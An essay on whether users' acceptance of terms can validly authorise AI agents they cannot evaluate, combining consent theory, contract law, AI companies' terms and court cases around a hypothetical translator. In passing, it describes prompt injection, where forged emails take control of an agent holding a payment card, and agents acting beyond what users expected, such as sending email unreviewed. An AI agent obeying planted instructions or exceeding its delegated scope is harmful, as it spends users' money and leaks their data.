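# Can people consent to AI systems they cannot evaluate?

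## What consent does and what makes it valid

Consent is permission to do something that would otherwise wrong the person who gives it. A patient consents to an operation, a homeowner to a visitor, and a volunteer to a drug trial. Law and ethics rely heavily on consent because it lets people decide what others may do with their bodies, belongings and private information. The person asking for consent often knows more than the person giving it, and much of the theory of consent concerns how this difference affects the permission.

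Companies that deploy AI systems, that is, make them available or use them on people outside of tests, ask users to accept terms first and then treat the acceptance as permission. Yet few users can judge how such a system works or what could go wrong with it. The question is whether their agreement can make a deployment legitimate. A legitimate deployment is more than lawful, because the company has a right to act that others have reason to accept.

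Suppose Ana, a translator with no technical training, signs up for an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks on its own rather than only answering questions. During set-up she clicks to accept the company's terms, connects her email account and payment card, and allows the agent to read her messages and make payments. Then she tells it to keep on top of her bills. *Delegation Rights* (2026) describes such agents as proxies inside the user's account. They can read information, fill in forms and run multi-step tasks there, but they have no independent right to be there and act only within the scope of the account holder's permission. What the agent may do for Ana therefore depends on what her permission covers and whether it is valid.

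### How consent changes what others may do

Many philosophers describe the power of consent as "moral magic", a phrase from the legal philosopher Heidi Hurd. In *The Moral Magic of Consent*, Hurd (1996) compares consenting with promising. People who promise put themselves under an obligation, while people who consent give someone else a right. Both do so just by deciding to, and nothing else in the world has to change. For example, a dinner guest and a trespasser may do the same things in the same room, and only the host's will distinguishes them. Hurd traces this power to autonomy, because respecting people as self-governing means letting them change what others may do to them.

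Surgery is the standard everyday case. Everyone has a duty not to cut other people open, and a patient's consent lifts that duty for a surgeon performing a particular operation. *Schloendorff v. Society of New York Hospital* (1914) shows how narrow that permission can be. Mary Schloendorff testified that she had agreed to an examination under ether and had told the doctors that there must be no operation. While she was unconscious, surgeons removed a tumour. The doctors disputed her story, but the Court of Appeals of New York took it as true for the purposes of the appeal and held that a surgeon who operates without consent commits an assault. It did not hold the hospital liable, because it found that the surgeons were not the hospital's servants. Consent attaches to an act under a certain description, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* explains, so Schloendorff's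 consent to an examination did not permit the surgeons to operate.

Unlike Schloendorff's case, Ana's involves permissions broader than her request. Her settings let the agent make any payment her card will cover, but she asked it to pay her bills. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) uses the term "delegation failure" for cases in which an agent doesn't act as the user expected when handing over a task. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, recommends keeping the agent's technical permissions separate from the user's request. If Ana's agent buys her a subscription she never wanted, its access to her card does not show that she consented to the purchase.

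Consent also releases people only from duties they have towards the person who gives it. Ana can give up her own complaint about a company's software reading her inbox, but not the complaints of the friends and clients who wrote the messages. Consent is also not the only thing that can make an act permissible. Bolinger (2019), in *Moral Risk and Communicating Consent*, points out that taking someone's mug without asking could be permissible if a life depended on it and the owner would suffer only mild inconvenience. So the company could still be wrong to deploy the agent even if Ana's consent were flawless, and a flaw in her consent would not by itself prove that the deployment was wrong.

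Suppose the agent pays a forged invoice. Ana did not consent to that payment; at most she accepted a risk of it. Hurd (2005), in *Was the Frog Prince Sexually Molested?*, a review of a book by the law professor Peter Westen, argues that consenting to a harm and accepting a risk of it differ more than lawyers tend to assume. Westen treats a patient who accepts a small chance of blindness from laser eye surgery as having consented, by a legal fiction, to the blindness itself. Hurd thinks that taking a risk is related to consent but has a weaker effect. It can give what she calls a "stained permission", under which the other party's conduct stays wrong but the person harmed loses the right to complain of it. Her example is a skating rink whose owner negligently kept the ice too hard. A skater who knows this and skates anyway, for sensible reasons, cannot complain when he falls, even though the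 owner was negligent.

Hurd admits that the idea is hard to limit. Someone who drives to the grocery store on New Year's Eve knows there are drunk drivers on the road, but nobody thinks she has given them permission to hit her. Hurd finds no satisfactory test that separates the driver from the skater. Ana's acceptance of risk looks weaker than either's, since both of them knew what the danger was.

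### Moral release, contract and political legitimacy

People use the word "consent" for at least three different things, and people arguing about AI can switch between them without anyone noticing.

In Hurd's account, consent releases someone from a moral duty. Dougherty (2020), in *Informed Consent, Disclosure, and Understanding*, defines valid consent as consent that does this. By his definition, a patient's consent can be invalid even if she says yes, signs the form and means it.

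A contract makes terms enforceable in court. Solove (2024) reports in *Murky Consent* that US courts often enforce one-sided standard terms that consumers never read, including terms that give up the right to sue or to join a class action. Courts can refuse to enforce agreements made under threat (duress) or terms that are too one-sided and unfair (unconscionability), but consumers rarely win on either ground. Enforceability doesn't settle whether the company wronged the person who clicked to accept, because a court can enforce terms that never released the company from any moral duty. Permission can also make an act acceptable without a contract, as when a neighbour borrows a mug with the owner's permission.

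Political legitimacy concerns rules and policies that bind a whole population, and it mostly doesn't depend on individual consent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of traffic regulations. Changing them can greatly affect accident rates, yet nobody thinks each citizen must agree first. If such a policy is legitimate, something other than individual consent makes it so. Similarly, a legislature doesn't need each person's consent to set rules for AI agents, and one person's consent can't give public authority to a deployment that affects many others.

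A company that produces the record of Ana's click therefore has good evidence of a contract, but it would have to argue for anything beyond that.

### The conditions of valid consent

Bioethicists commonly list five conditions for what medicine calls informed consent. The person must have the capacity to decide, receive the relevant facts, understand them, decide voluntarily, and give consent, usually by some recognisable act of agreement.

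Capacity rules out young children and people who are unconscious or gravely confused, so somebody else has to decide for them. Voluntariness rules out threats, but it is less clear whether it also rules out a poor set of options. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a poor man who can get a life-saving drug only by joining a risky or very unpleasant study. Some writers call his consent involuntary. But the same reasoning would void the consent of a rich patient whose only alternative to an unpleasant drug is death, and it is surely permissible to treat her. Ana is an adult and nobody threatened her, so she probably meets both conditions. That would be less clear if all her clients began to insist on dealing with agents.

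Disclosure means telling a person the relevant facts, whether or not they take them in. Dougherty shows why it matters with a case based loosely on a real one. A physician fails to mention that removing a patient's prostate will make him sterile, and the patient, who is unwilling to become sterile, signs the consent form. Dougherty argues that his consent is invalid because it results from the physician's breach of a duty to put him in a good enough position to decide. The same principle applies when a doctor's sedative makes a patient less concerned about risk, or when an officer threatens an innocent person with prison unless she joins a study. If the missing fact had no bearing on the patient's decision, the physician was still negligent, but the negligence did not produce the consent and so does not invalidate it. On this principle, a fact that the company kept from Ana would count against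 her consent only if her not knowing it helps explain why she agreed.

Basic understanding means knowing roughly what act one is permitting. Full understanding also includes the act's purpose, risks, benefits, and alternatives. The prostate patient had basic understanding because he knew what the surgeon would remove. Ana has it too, since she knows that a program will read her mail and spend her money, but she knows very little about the risks. Philosophers disagree about which kind of understanding valid consent requires, and whether Ana's consent is valid depends a good deal on who is right.

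The act of agreement is also disputed, though it looks like the easy condition. Hurd holds that consent is a state of mind, and that words and gestures are only evidence of it. She discusses an 1891 American case in which a woman joined a line of newly arrived immigrants and held out her arm, not realising that a doctor was about to vaccinate her against smallpox. Hurd writes that people who yield in ignorance merely acquiesce, so on her view the woman did not consent and the doctor violated her rights. In Hurd's view, his reasonable mistake excuses him but does not justify what he did.

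Bolinger objects that people need to be able to tell whether others have given them permission. They cannot read minds, so communicative behaviour must ordinarily be enough. A company that receives millions of clicks will prefer Bolinger's view to Hurd's, but the view helps the company less than it might hope, because Bolinger deliberately sets aside cases in which the person lacks crucial information. Ana's click may clearly signal consent, yet her consent may still be invalid because she knows too little about what she is agreeing to.

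### What privacy law, contract and research require

The standard American approach to privacy, known as notice and choice, requires the least for consent to count. An organisation posts a notice of what it does with personal data, and the law treats people as consenting if they don't opt out or if they keep doing business with it. Solove traces the approach to the late 1990s, when websites began posting such notices voluntarily and the Federal Trade Commission, a US consumer-protection agency, started to act against firms that broke the promises in them. Congress enacted a version for financial institutions in 1999, and about a dozen states had passed similar consumer privacy laws by 2023. Some US statutes, including the one on children's data, require express consent instead.

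The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) sets a stricter standard. It defines consent as a "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous" indication of a person's wishes, made by a statement or a clear affirmative action. Silence and pre-ticked boxes do not count. The organisation must be able to prove that the person consented, and the person may withdraw consent for future processing. These rules apply only where a company relies on consent, one of six lawful grounds for handling personal data. Another ground is that the processing is necessary to perform a contract with the person, so a European provider might handle some of Ana's data without asking for this kind of consent.

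In contract law, an outward sign of assent, such as a signature or a click on "I agree", generally counts as consent even if the person did not read or understand the terms.

Research ethics requires much more. The Nuremberg Code, a response to Nazi experiments, calls the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential" and requires enough knowledge and comprehension for "an understanding and enlightened decision". Investigators normally explain the purpose, methods, risks, benefits and alternatives before participants sign, and participants may leave at any point. Ordinary medicine was slower to adopt this standard. LSU Law's *Defining Consent* says that consent to treatment historically meant only getting the patient's permission before starting. Schloendorff won her point on that older ground because she had said no, so the court did not need to consider how well she had been informed.

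Even in research, the consent required depends on the risk. US regulations let review boards waive consent for some studies that carry no more than minimal risk, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy concludes that the need for robust consent grows with an intervention's risk, its impact and the conflicts of interest of whoever carries it out. By that standard, an agent with a payment card and a private inbox, run by a company that profits from its use, needs more than minimal consent. Ana's click would probably satisfy an American court in a contract dispute, but no research ethics board would accept it for a risky trial. Under the GDPR, her consent would be doubtful if one button covered several different uses of her data, because the regulation calls for separate consent to each.

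### Four ways of being unable to evaluate a system

Ana cannot evaluate her agent, but that sentence could describe several different predicaments, with different remedies.

Part of Ana's trouble is that she lacks expertise. Her agent reads whatever arrives in her inbox, which exposes it to prompt injection, an attack in which someone plants instructions in text the agent will read. A security engineer who knew that the agent also held a payment card would worry at once, but Ana would need someone to explain why the combination is dangerous. Training only partly solves the problem. *Let the Agent Do It?* found that people who build software for a living often understand agents mainly from their visible behavior, and Solove writes that even experts cannot fully understand what algorithms will do with personal data.

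Expertise doesn't help users who lack the facts, and companies may withhold them. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which documents 30 widely used agents, found no public information for 135 of 240 safety-related entries. Only four of the agents came with agent-specific safety evaluations. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which assesses how much AI developers disclose, covered six companies that prepared no report for it: Anthropic, xAI, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and Mistral. These findings don't prove concealment, because a company with a blank entry may never have run the test, and one that prepared no report for the index may publish its own technical documents. Still, a user in Ana's position could not have looked up most of the safety information covered by the agent index.

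How much the company should have told her depends on the standard of disclosure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes three that medical law has used. The professional standard requires doctors to disclose what practitioners customarily mention. The reasonable-person standard requires them to disclose what a reasonable patient would find pertinent, and the individual standard what the particular patient would find pertinent, given her own idea of what is good for her. Under the professional standard, an AI company could disclose little if its competitors also disclosed little. Under the reasonable-person standard, it would have to disclose more, since a reasonable person about to hand over a payment card would surely want to know whether anyone had tested the agent against forged invoices.

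There are some facts about AI agents that nobody knows yet. In *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026) report on a three-day workshop in Valencia where thirty experts discussed the risks of agents. According to the paper, agents do not act the same way every time, and they behave differently when chained with other agents than when evaluated alone. If Ana's agent deals with a supplier's billing agent, tests of her agent alone will not show what the two will do together. The workshop collected expert judgement, not measurements, so it is better evidence that this gap in knowledge exists than of its size.

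Bioethicists generally accept that a patient can still give informed consent when side effects are unknown purely because the science is young. Ana may know equally little about a danger whether the company hid it or nobody had discovered it, but only hiding it would breach the duty that Dougherty describes. A company that wants its users' consent to count on the same grounds as a patient's should presumably tell them how much it does not know.

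Finally, the system may change after Ana agrees to it. The company can replace the model underneath her agent, or connect the agent to new tools, months later. Jenkins and colleagues ask when a one-time certification of an agent is enough and who should watch for drift after deployment, and the same question applies to one-time consent. Where nobody could foresee the changes, Ana's ignorance is radical, meaning that no explanation, disclosure or testing at sign-up could have removed it, however honest the company and however expert she was. The company can ask her again when the system changes, or let her withdraw, but withdrawing affects only what happens afterwards and does not by itself recover a payment already made.

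Ana is ignorant in all four ways at once, and the speed of agents leaves little time to catch the consequences. *Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (2026) notes that a single instruction can set off a run that spends money and contacts outside services before the user sees any result. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an agent called OpenClaw, found that regret about delegating was most pronounced after a task in which the agent sent an email. Most participants thought the email itself was adequate or good, but were troubled that it had gone out without a final check. One participant had a basic understanding of the act and had told the agent to send the email, but still thought a safeguard should have held it back for review. For some users, agreeing in advance to a kind of action is evidently different from approving the particular email or payment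 when it comes.

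## The view that accepting the terms is enough

On the simplest view of Ana's case, she clicked to accept the company's terms, so the company may run the agent and she has to accept the results. People who defend this view think that an adult who accepts a contract is bound by everything in it, and that both customers and companies would be worse off if the law worked differently. They rarely claim that Ana read the terms or understood the system.

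### The case for enforcing unread terms

The case for this view is partly practical, since a company with millions of customers can't negotiate with each of them, and a lawyer's advice on a $20 subscription would cost many times the subscription. Using one set of terms for everyone lets the company estimate what it might owe when things go wrong and price the product accordingly. Anthropic states in its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) that its limits on liability are essential and that it would not offer the service on these terms without them. A rule that bound only the few customers who read the terms carefully would also let everyone else keep the benefits and escape the burdens.

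Defenders also argue that adults' choices deserve respect. People take risks they haven't studied whenever they board a plane or sign a mortgage. The usual legal reasoning, as described in *Disconsents* (Levinson and Pozen, 2026), is that individuals tend to know their own interests better than officials do, so the transactions they agree to will presumably leave them better off, and that letting them choose respects their autonomy. Ana knows how many evenings she loses to invoices. If she would rather risk an occasional mistaken payment than lose those evenings, a court that released her from the bargain would be protecting her from a choice she is entitled to make. Releasing her might also make companies less willing to sell her an agent.

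The remaining worry is that companies will hide outrageous clauses in terms that hardly anyone reads. Defenders answer that competition and the courts will remove the worst of them. A company usually can't tell which customers read its terms, so if enough careful buyers, journalists and consumer groups check them and complain, offering decent terms to everyone is more profitable. Where competition fails, judges can refuse to enforce an unconscionable clause.

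The second safeguard is weaker than it sounds, since Solove reports that consumers rarely win on that ground. Federal law also limits what judges can do. In *AT&T Mobility v. Concepcion* (2011), the US Supreme Court held that the Federal Arbitration Act overrode a California rule under which courts had refused to enforce many class-action waivers in consumer contracts.

### Blanket assent and its limits

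Karl Llewellyn, the American law professor who led the drafting of the Uniform Commercial Code, gave this view its best-known theory in *The Common Law Tradition* (1960). He conceded that customers do not agree to the individual clauses of a printed form. They agree specifically to the broad type of transaction and to the few terms they have bargained over, which he called "dickered" terms. They give the rest what he called blanket assent, which means they agree to the standard contract as a whole without reading or approving its particular terms.

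On Llewellyn's theory, blanket assent covers only terms that are "not unreasonable or indecent" and that do not undermine the reasonable meaning of what the parties did bargain over. For example, someone who buys a car with a one-year guarantee might accept an unread clause about how to report a fault, but would not have accepted one that excludes the engine from the guarantee.

Ana didn't negotiate any of the terms, but she did notice the price, the agent's access to her email and card, and the promise that it would keep up with her bills. Her blanket assent would cover routine clauses about billing dates or which state's law applies. A clause requiring her to check every payment before it goes out would be harder to include, because it would take away much of what she was paying for.

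Much therefore depends on what counts as "unreasonable", and the theory gives Ana no practical way to work that out when she signs up. A judge decides later, if somebody brings a case.

The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics, took a similar approach in its *Restatement of the Law, Consumer Contracts*, published in 2024. A Restatement sets out the rules that courts have developed, and courts often follow it but don't have to. This one admits that consumers do not know what they are accepting, and describes keeping up with the terms of all their daily transactions as irrational and hardly possible for most people. It nevertheless makes it easy for a business to bring its standard terms into a contract. The business must give reasonable notice of the terms and a reasonable opportunity to review them, and the consumer must signal agreement to the transaction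 but need not open the document.

In exchange, the Restatement relies on courts to strike out unconscionable clauses, and it treats any clause that unreasonably limits a business's liability for death or injury as especially suspect. More than twenty state attorneys general opposed a 2019 draft, arguing that it gave up important protections for too little in return. Their complaint seems right at least where the sums are small, because a consumer who never gets to court loses the protection of real agreement and receives nothing for it.

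Llewellyn and the Institute both defend unread terms only if there is some check on what the terms say. So a company that relies on their reasoning has to show both that Ana accepted the terms and that a court should be willing to enforce them.

### What the AI companies' terms contain

The large AI companies' consumer terms for the United States are very similar. OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026) offer ChatGPT "as is", with no warranty that it will be accurate, secure or fit for any particular purpose. Anthropic, Google and SpaceXSI also use the phrase "as is" in their terms. Google (2026) begins its terms by acknowledging that "it's tempting to skip" them. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) cover the Grok chatbot except when people use it on the social network X.

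All four companies cap what a user can recover after a loss at the larger of two amounts.

| Company | Limit on what it will pay | Where most disputes go | How new terms take effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $100 or twelve months' fees | Arbitration, unless the user opts out within 30 days | 30 days' notice of changes that materially harm users; others on posting |
| Anthropic | $100 or six months' fees | Courts in San Francisco | Continued use after posting or notice |
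| Google | $200 or twelve months' fees | Courts in Santa Clara County, California | Reasonable notice of material changes, except for new features and urgent cases |
| SpaceXSI | $100 or the amount paid | Courts in two Texas counties, with arbitration as a fallback | Continued use after the change |

Suppose Ana has paid $20 a month for a year when her agent pays a forged invoice for $3,000. Even if she proved the company was at fault, it would owe her at most $120 under Anthropic's formula and $240 under each of the others. If the agent leaked a confidential translation and she lost a client as a result, she could expect nothing, since all four exclude such losses. But these limits apply only as far as the law allows. Google also accepts full liability for gross negligence and wilful misconduct, and SpaceXSI makes the same exception to its cap.

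OpenAI is the only one of the four that makes arbitration, a private process in which an arbitrator replaces the judge, the normal way to settle disputes. It still lets users take small claims to court. Both OpenAI and SpaceXSI bar class actions, in which many people with similar losses sue together. This bar may matter more to Ana than the arbitration, because few lawyers would take on a single claim worth $240. SpaceXSI also shortens the time for suing to one year for claims under federal law.

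The terms also give the companies rights over what users type. OpenAI and Anthropic both train models on users' chats unless the user opts out, and Anthropic may still train on conversations the user has rated or it has flagged for safety review. SpaceXSI lets logged-in users choose. In its October privacy notice for the Gemini apps, Google (2026) says that it uses people's data to improve its AI models and that human reviewers see some of it, and it asks users not to enter confidential information. In a version from May, Google (2026) says users can control whether their activity is used to improve the models. Human review continues even if users turn off the setting that keeps their activity, because Google still uses reviewers to help protect itself, its users and the public.

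X also claims broad rights. Its January 2026 terms count prompts and the chatbot's answers as user content, according to CryptoSlate's *X claims the right to share your private AI chats with everyone*. ConductAtlas' *X Terms of Service*, a machine-written summary of the October terms, quotes a licence to train AI models on what users submit. A translator with many unpublished client documents in their inbox has more reason than most to care about such clauses, and a reasonable person might well not expect them in a contract for paying bills.

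Terms can also change after users sign up. X's *Updates to our Terms of Service* (2026), posted on 9 September, announced that using the service on or after 9 October would count as agreeing to the new version. The product can change too, since Anthropic reserves the right to modify its services at any time without notice. Under the 2024 Restatement, users should get reasonable notice of a changed term and a reasonable chance to reject it. If the only way to reject it is to leave, someone who relies on an agent for much of her work may have little chance to do so.

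### Who answers for what the agent does

The most important clauses for Ana deal with agents directly. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for what its agents do and share on their behalf, including any transactions. Users must set suitable limits, review the agent's actions, monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to their bank or payment provider. Anthropic makes users responsible for all the actions its software takes for them, and has them acknowledge that these actions may not be free of errors or "operate as you intended". X's October terms make users responsible for features that "perform autonomous actions on your behalf". SpaceXSI goes furthest, disclaiming all liability, as far as the law permits, for agents' actions, which it expressly defines to include dealings with financial institutions.

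Google's *Gemini Enterprise for Customer Experience- Essentials Additional Terms of Service* similarly makes business customers "solely responsible" for supervising the agents and for everything they do. Google's *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks & workflows in Gemini Apps*, a consumer help page for an agent that can tidy an inbox, advises against typing payment or sign-in details into a task. That advice addresses a specific danger, and Ana would be much more likely to benefit from it than from a general disclaimer.

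Some of this allocation is fair. Only Ana knows which bills are hers and how much she can afford to lose, so she should set the spending limit. If she tells the agent to pay an invoice for the wrong month and it does, she can hardly blame the company. But the clauses don't separate her mistakes from the company's. The developer can look for, and perhaps repair, a weakness that lets a forged email control the agent, but Ana can't find it. OpenAI asks for oversight "appropriate to the task and its potential consequences", and a person who can't evaluate the system will struggle to know what oversight is appropriate.

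The similarity of the clauses is some evidence against the hope that competition will eliminate harsh terms. Loyal Agents, a project that compares AI companies' terms, gives the consumer terms for ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok the same label, "implicit risk allocation". The similarity may be innocent, because companies that sell similar products face similar risks and may need similar protection. The terms also still differ in some ways, for instance on arbitration. But even a customer who compared them carefully would struggle to buy an agent from a company that accepts the cost of the agent's mistakes.

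### What courts have done when companies relied on their terms

The AI Downside's *When an AI Tool Harms You, Who’s Actually Liable?* (2026) recounts a case in which Air Canada argued, in effect, that its chatbot was legally distinct from the airline and responsible for its own actions. Jake Moffatt, who was grieving a relative, had asked the chatbot on the airline's website about bereavement fares. It replied that he could book at once and claim the discount within 90 days. The airline's actual policy, on another page of the site, did not allow this, and Air Canada refused his claim.

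British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal rejected that argument in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024). It held that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, whether a page or a chatbot supplied it, and ordered Air Canada to pay damages. The airline had also relied on its tariff, the document that sets out its conditions of carriage, but never gave the tribunal a copy of the relevant part. The decision does not bind other courts, and it leaves open what would have happened if Air Canada had produced a clear clause warning customers not to rely on the chatbot. The newer clauses on agents make the customer responsible for the software, rather than treating the software as responsible for itself, as Air Canada did.

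*Garcia v. Character Technologies* shows how a claim can proceed despite the contract. Megan Garcia sued the maker of the Character.AI chatbot, its founders and Google in October 2024, after the death of her fourteen-year-old son. In 2025 a federal judge in Florida refused to dismiss the case. As The AI Downside explains, the judge treated the app as a product under product-liability law and let claims of negligence and wrongful death go ahead. Treating the app as a product matters because a manufacturer's duty not to sell dangerously defective products doesn't come from its contract with the buyer. The parties later settled, so no court decided whether the companies were liable.

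OpenAI relied on its terms in *Raine v. OpenAI*. Matthew and Maria Raine sued in a California state court in August 2025, alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to the suicide of their sixteen-year-old son, Adam. In its answer that November, OpenAI denied causing his death and attributed the harm partly to misuse of the product. It noted that its terms required users under 18 to have a parent's permission, and that its rules prohibited using the service for self-harm or bypassing its safeguards. It also cited the clause under which users rely on the chatbot's output at their own risk.

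OpenAI's answer states its defences, so it shows how a company may use its terms but not whether a court will agree. A defence based on acceptance is difficult here because California law lets minors disaffirm most contracts and Adam's parents are suing partly on their own behalf. The filing also shows that a company can use its terms for more than capping damages. OpenAI cited its rules as evidence that the user was at fault, which is a much larger role for a document that few people read.

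Companies' terms may protect them less outside the United States. The AI Downside notes that British and European consumer law can treat a clause as unfair if it excludes a business's liability for its own negligence. But a customer still has to challenge the clause, and most won't do so over a few hundred dollars.

### Connecticut's law on AI subscriptions

Connecticut still relies on customers accepting the terms, but has tried to make their acceptance better informed. PYMNTS's *Connecticut Makes AI’s Fine Print a Consumer Protection Issue* (2026) describes a state law, in force since 1 October, that covers certain companies selling generative AI by subscription. Before a customer buys or renews, these companies must disclose the material terms in writing and obtain written confirmation that the customer accepts them. The disclosure must give a reasonable consumer enough information to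 decide whether to subscribe. It must include limits on usage, such as how many images a customer can create, and any right the company keeps to remove features or reduce their quality during the subscription. The attorney general can enforce the law under the state's rules on unfair and deceptive trade practices.

The law deals well with one of Ana's problems. She would learn before paying that the company could take away a feature she needs, and she wouldn't have to bring a lawsuit herself to make the company comply. But the disclosures that PYMNTS lists mainly concern how much service a customer gets for the money. A company could describe its usage limits perfectly and still tell her nothing about forged invoices. The written confirmation could also give the company a better record that she had accepted the terms.

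### Whether an enforceable contract settles the moral question

A court's good reasons for enforcing terms can have little to do with what a particular customer agreed to. Predictable contracts keep prices down, and judges can't investigate what went through each customer's mind. These reasons support a general rule of enforcement, and Ana may benefit from that rule as a customer, but they don't show that she released the company from any duty when she clicked.

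Most of the clauses that protect the companies don't look like permissions. A cap on damages limits how much Ana can recover if the company wrongs her, and a one-year deadline limits when she can sue. If SpaceXSI carelessly caused her a loss and she sued under federal law after thirteen months, she might lose because of the deadline. The company would still have been careless, just as a borrower still owes a friend money after the time for suing has run out. The training licence is different because it purports to let the company do something it might not otherwise be entitled to do.

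Ana also can't consent for her clients by accepting terms like these. Anthropic and OpenAI both require users to promise that they have all the permissions needed for anything they enter into the service. If Ana hasn't asked her clients, her promise is false, and her clients still haven't consented. Levinson and Pozen observe that, even in the standard legal case for consent, the law no longer presumes a transaction to be socially valuable when it harms people who did not agree to it.

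A defender could reply that people often give morally real consent to details they don't know. A diner who tells the chef to choose has agreed to dishes she couldn't name, and she can't complain merely because one of them is octopus. The reply is a good one and shows that blanket assent can be more than a legal fiction. The diner's consent is real because she knows she is leaving the choice to someone else and has a fair idea of the range. She has not agreed to spoiled fish, even if a notice at the back of the menu makes all food the customer's responsibility. Llewellyn's limit on unreasonable terms makes moral sense for the same reason.

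Using the service "at your own risk" therefore counts for more when the user, like Hurd's skater, knows the risk. Ana agreed to let software pay her bills and could probably expect a few ordinary mistakes, such as paying a bill twice, but she had no reason to expect attacks hidden in her email.

Levinson and Pozen argue that Americans have been losing faith in many kinds of consent that the law still treats as valid. They say they know of no polling that measures this, and they infer it from signs of discontent across many areas of law. Even if they are right, this loss of faith would not make Ana's contract unenforceable, though it would make the contract a poor way to persuade people that the company had a right to act as it did.

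If accepting the terms is enough, the company may run Ana's agent, and she bears the loss from the forged invoice except for what the cap lets her recover. An American court might well reach that result. But the company wronged her, whatever the court awards, if it knew that forged emails could take control of the agent and sold it to her without a warning.

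## The view that consent without understanding is void

Even a frank company might fail to get Ana's consent. Suppose its set-up page had warned her that forged emails could take control of the agent. She might have read the warning, not realized that it put her payment card at risk, and clicked anyway. A court would probably still hold her to the contract. But on one influential view in bioethics, her click would not have released the company from any duty to her, because people can't consent to what they don't understand.

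### Consent as autonomous authorisation

Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp, two American bioethicists, gave this view its standard statement in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986). In their account, a consenting patient uses her authority over her own body to give a doctor the right to act, and she takes on some responsibility for what the doctor then does. They call this authorisation. A patient who signs a form because a nurse put it in front of her has complied with a request, but she may not have authorised anything.

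Faden and Beauchamp argue that a person's authorisation counts only if it is autonomous, which means she must act intentionally, with understanding, and free of control by others. An action is either intentional or not, but understanding and freedom from control come in degrees, and hardly anyone has either completely. Faden and Beauchamp therefore require a substantial degree of each. Someone who doesn't substantially understand a procedure hasn't given informed consent to it, even if she signed a consent form.

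Substantial understanding covers the same subjects as full understanding, but the patient only needs to grasp the facts she would think worth considering in her decision. Before heart surgery, she doesn't need to know what thread the surgeon uses for the stitches, but she does need to understand that she is giving permission and isn't just hearing about a decision the doctor has already made.

Dougherty points out that this view doesn't require the understanding to come from disclosure, since the patient might be a medical expert herself. A security engineer could give valid consent to an agent like Ana's without reading any of the warnings, while Ana could read them all and still not understand enough for her consent to be valid. Neil Manson and Onora O'Neill also hold that valid consent requires understanding, but for a different reason. They treat consent as a kind of communication, which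 fails if one party doesn't understand what the other has to convey.

Dougherty doubts that authorisation always requires even a rough idea of the act, because it seems possible to consent to a surprise. A defender could reply that someone who agrees to a friend's birthday surprise knows the friend, and so has a fair idea of what might happen. Ana has known her agent for only about ten minutes, so she has less basis for predicting what it might do.

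Faden and Beauchamp separate this moral sense of informed consent from an institutional one, in which consent is whatever satisfies the rules of a hospital or a court. A mature teenager might autonomously authorise an operation and still be too young to consent in law, while an adult who signs a consent form without understanding it may satisfy the law without autonomously authorising the operation.

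### How the research codes adopted the standard

The Nuremberg Code comes from the American judges' 1947 judgment in the trial of Nazi doctors. It requires volunteers to understand what they are consenting to, and makes whoever runs an experiment personally responsible for the quality of the consent. It also requires researchers to explain the hazards "reasonably to be expected", so a volunteer can consent to an experiment with some unknown risks.

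The US Congress set up a national commission on research ethics in 1974, after the public learned that government doctors in Tuskegee, Alabama, had watched black men with syphilis for decades without treating them. Beauchamp worked for the commission and helped write its Belmont Report (1979). The report divides consent into information, comprehension and voluntariness. It makes investigators responsible for checking that subjects have understood. This duty grows with the risk, and the report suggests an oral or written test in some cases. Ana took no such test before she connected her card.

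The Common Rule, the federal regulations that govern most research funded by the US government, turned these principles into law in 1991. The current version requires consent forms to begin with a concise summary of the main reasons for and against taking part, and requires researchers to present the information in a way that helps people understand it. This is weaker than Faden and Beauchamp's requirement, because researchers can usually comply without checking whether anyone understood. Consent forms also may not ask subjects to waive their legal rights or release the researchers from liability for negligence, so much of the liability language in AI companies' terms would not be allowed in one.

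### Scope, withdrawal and the autonomy trap

Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, argue that AI undermines consent in three ways, which they call the scope problem, the temporality problem and the autonomy trap. They write mainly about people whose data goes into AI systems, but Ana is one of those people as well as a user.

The scope problem is that nobody can foresee everything a generative system might do with their data. Pistilli and Trevelin describe a voice actor who lets a company use recordings of her voice for audiobooks. Once the company has trained a model on them, the model could produce hate speech or financial advice in her voice. People also can't foresee what a company will infer about them. The retailer Target used purchases such as vitamins and unscented products to work out which customers were pregnant, and a father learned of his teenage daughter's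 pregnancy after the company sent her advertisements for baby products.

The voice actor's consent to audiobooks looks valid, but it doesn't cover hate speech, just as Mary Schloendorff's consent to an examination didn't cover an operation. The scope problem is more serious when a company asks for permission to "train AI models" without limiting what the models may do, because the actor then can't tell what she is permitting. Ana would be in the same position if the company trained on her inbox under a broad licence.

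The temporality problem is that people can't effectively withdraw their consent. If Ana asked the company to delete her emails after it had trained a model on them, it could delete its copies, but the emails would still influence the model. Pistilli and Trevelin write that removing this influence would require training the model again, at great expense, and that traces might remain even then. Researchers are working on "machine unlearning", for example by dividing the training data into parts so that a company has to retrain only on the affected part. These methods are still hard to use on large models, and they can't recall text or images that people have already shared.

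People can validly consent to things they can't undo, including most surgery, but they need to know beforehand that they can't undo them. But the GDPR gives people a right to withdraw consent, and companies often offer to delete data on request. If Ana agreed because she thought she could change her mind later, she misunderstood something important about what she was agreeing to.

In the autonomy trap, agreeing now leaves a person with fewer choices later. Pistilli and Trevelin give the example of people who let companies collect their financial histories, which lending algorithms then use to classify them as risky and limit their access to credit, housing or jobs. This seems the weakest of the three as an objection to consent. People can validly consent to a mortgage, even though it also limits what they can do for decades. If their consent in the lending example is invalid, that is because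 they didn't know lenders would use their data this way.

In *Can AI Be Consentful?* (2025), a Hugging Face blog post about the same research, Pistilli proposes that companies ask people for consent again whenever a system gains new abilities, and let them specify how their data may be transformed and combined. Both ideas would help with scope, but Ana didn't understand the first request, and they would give her many more to read.

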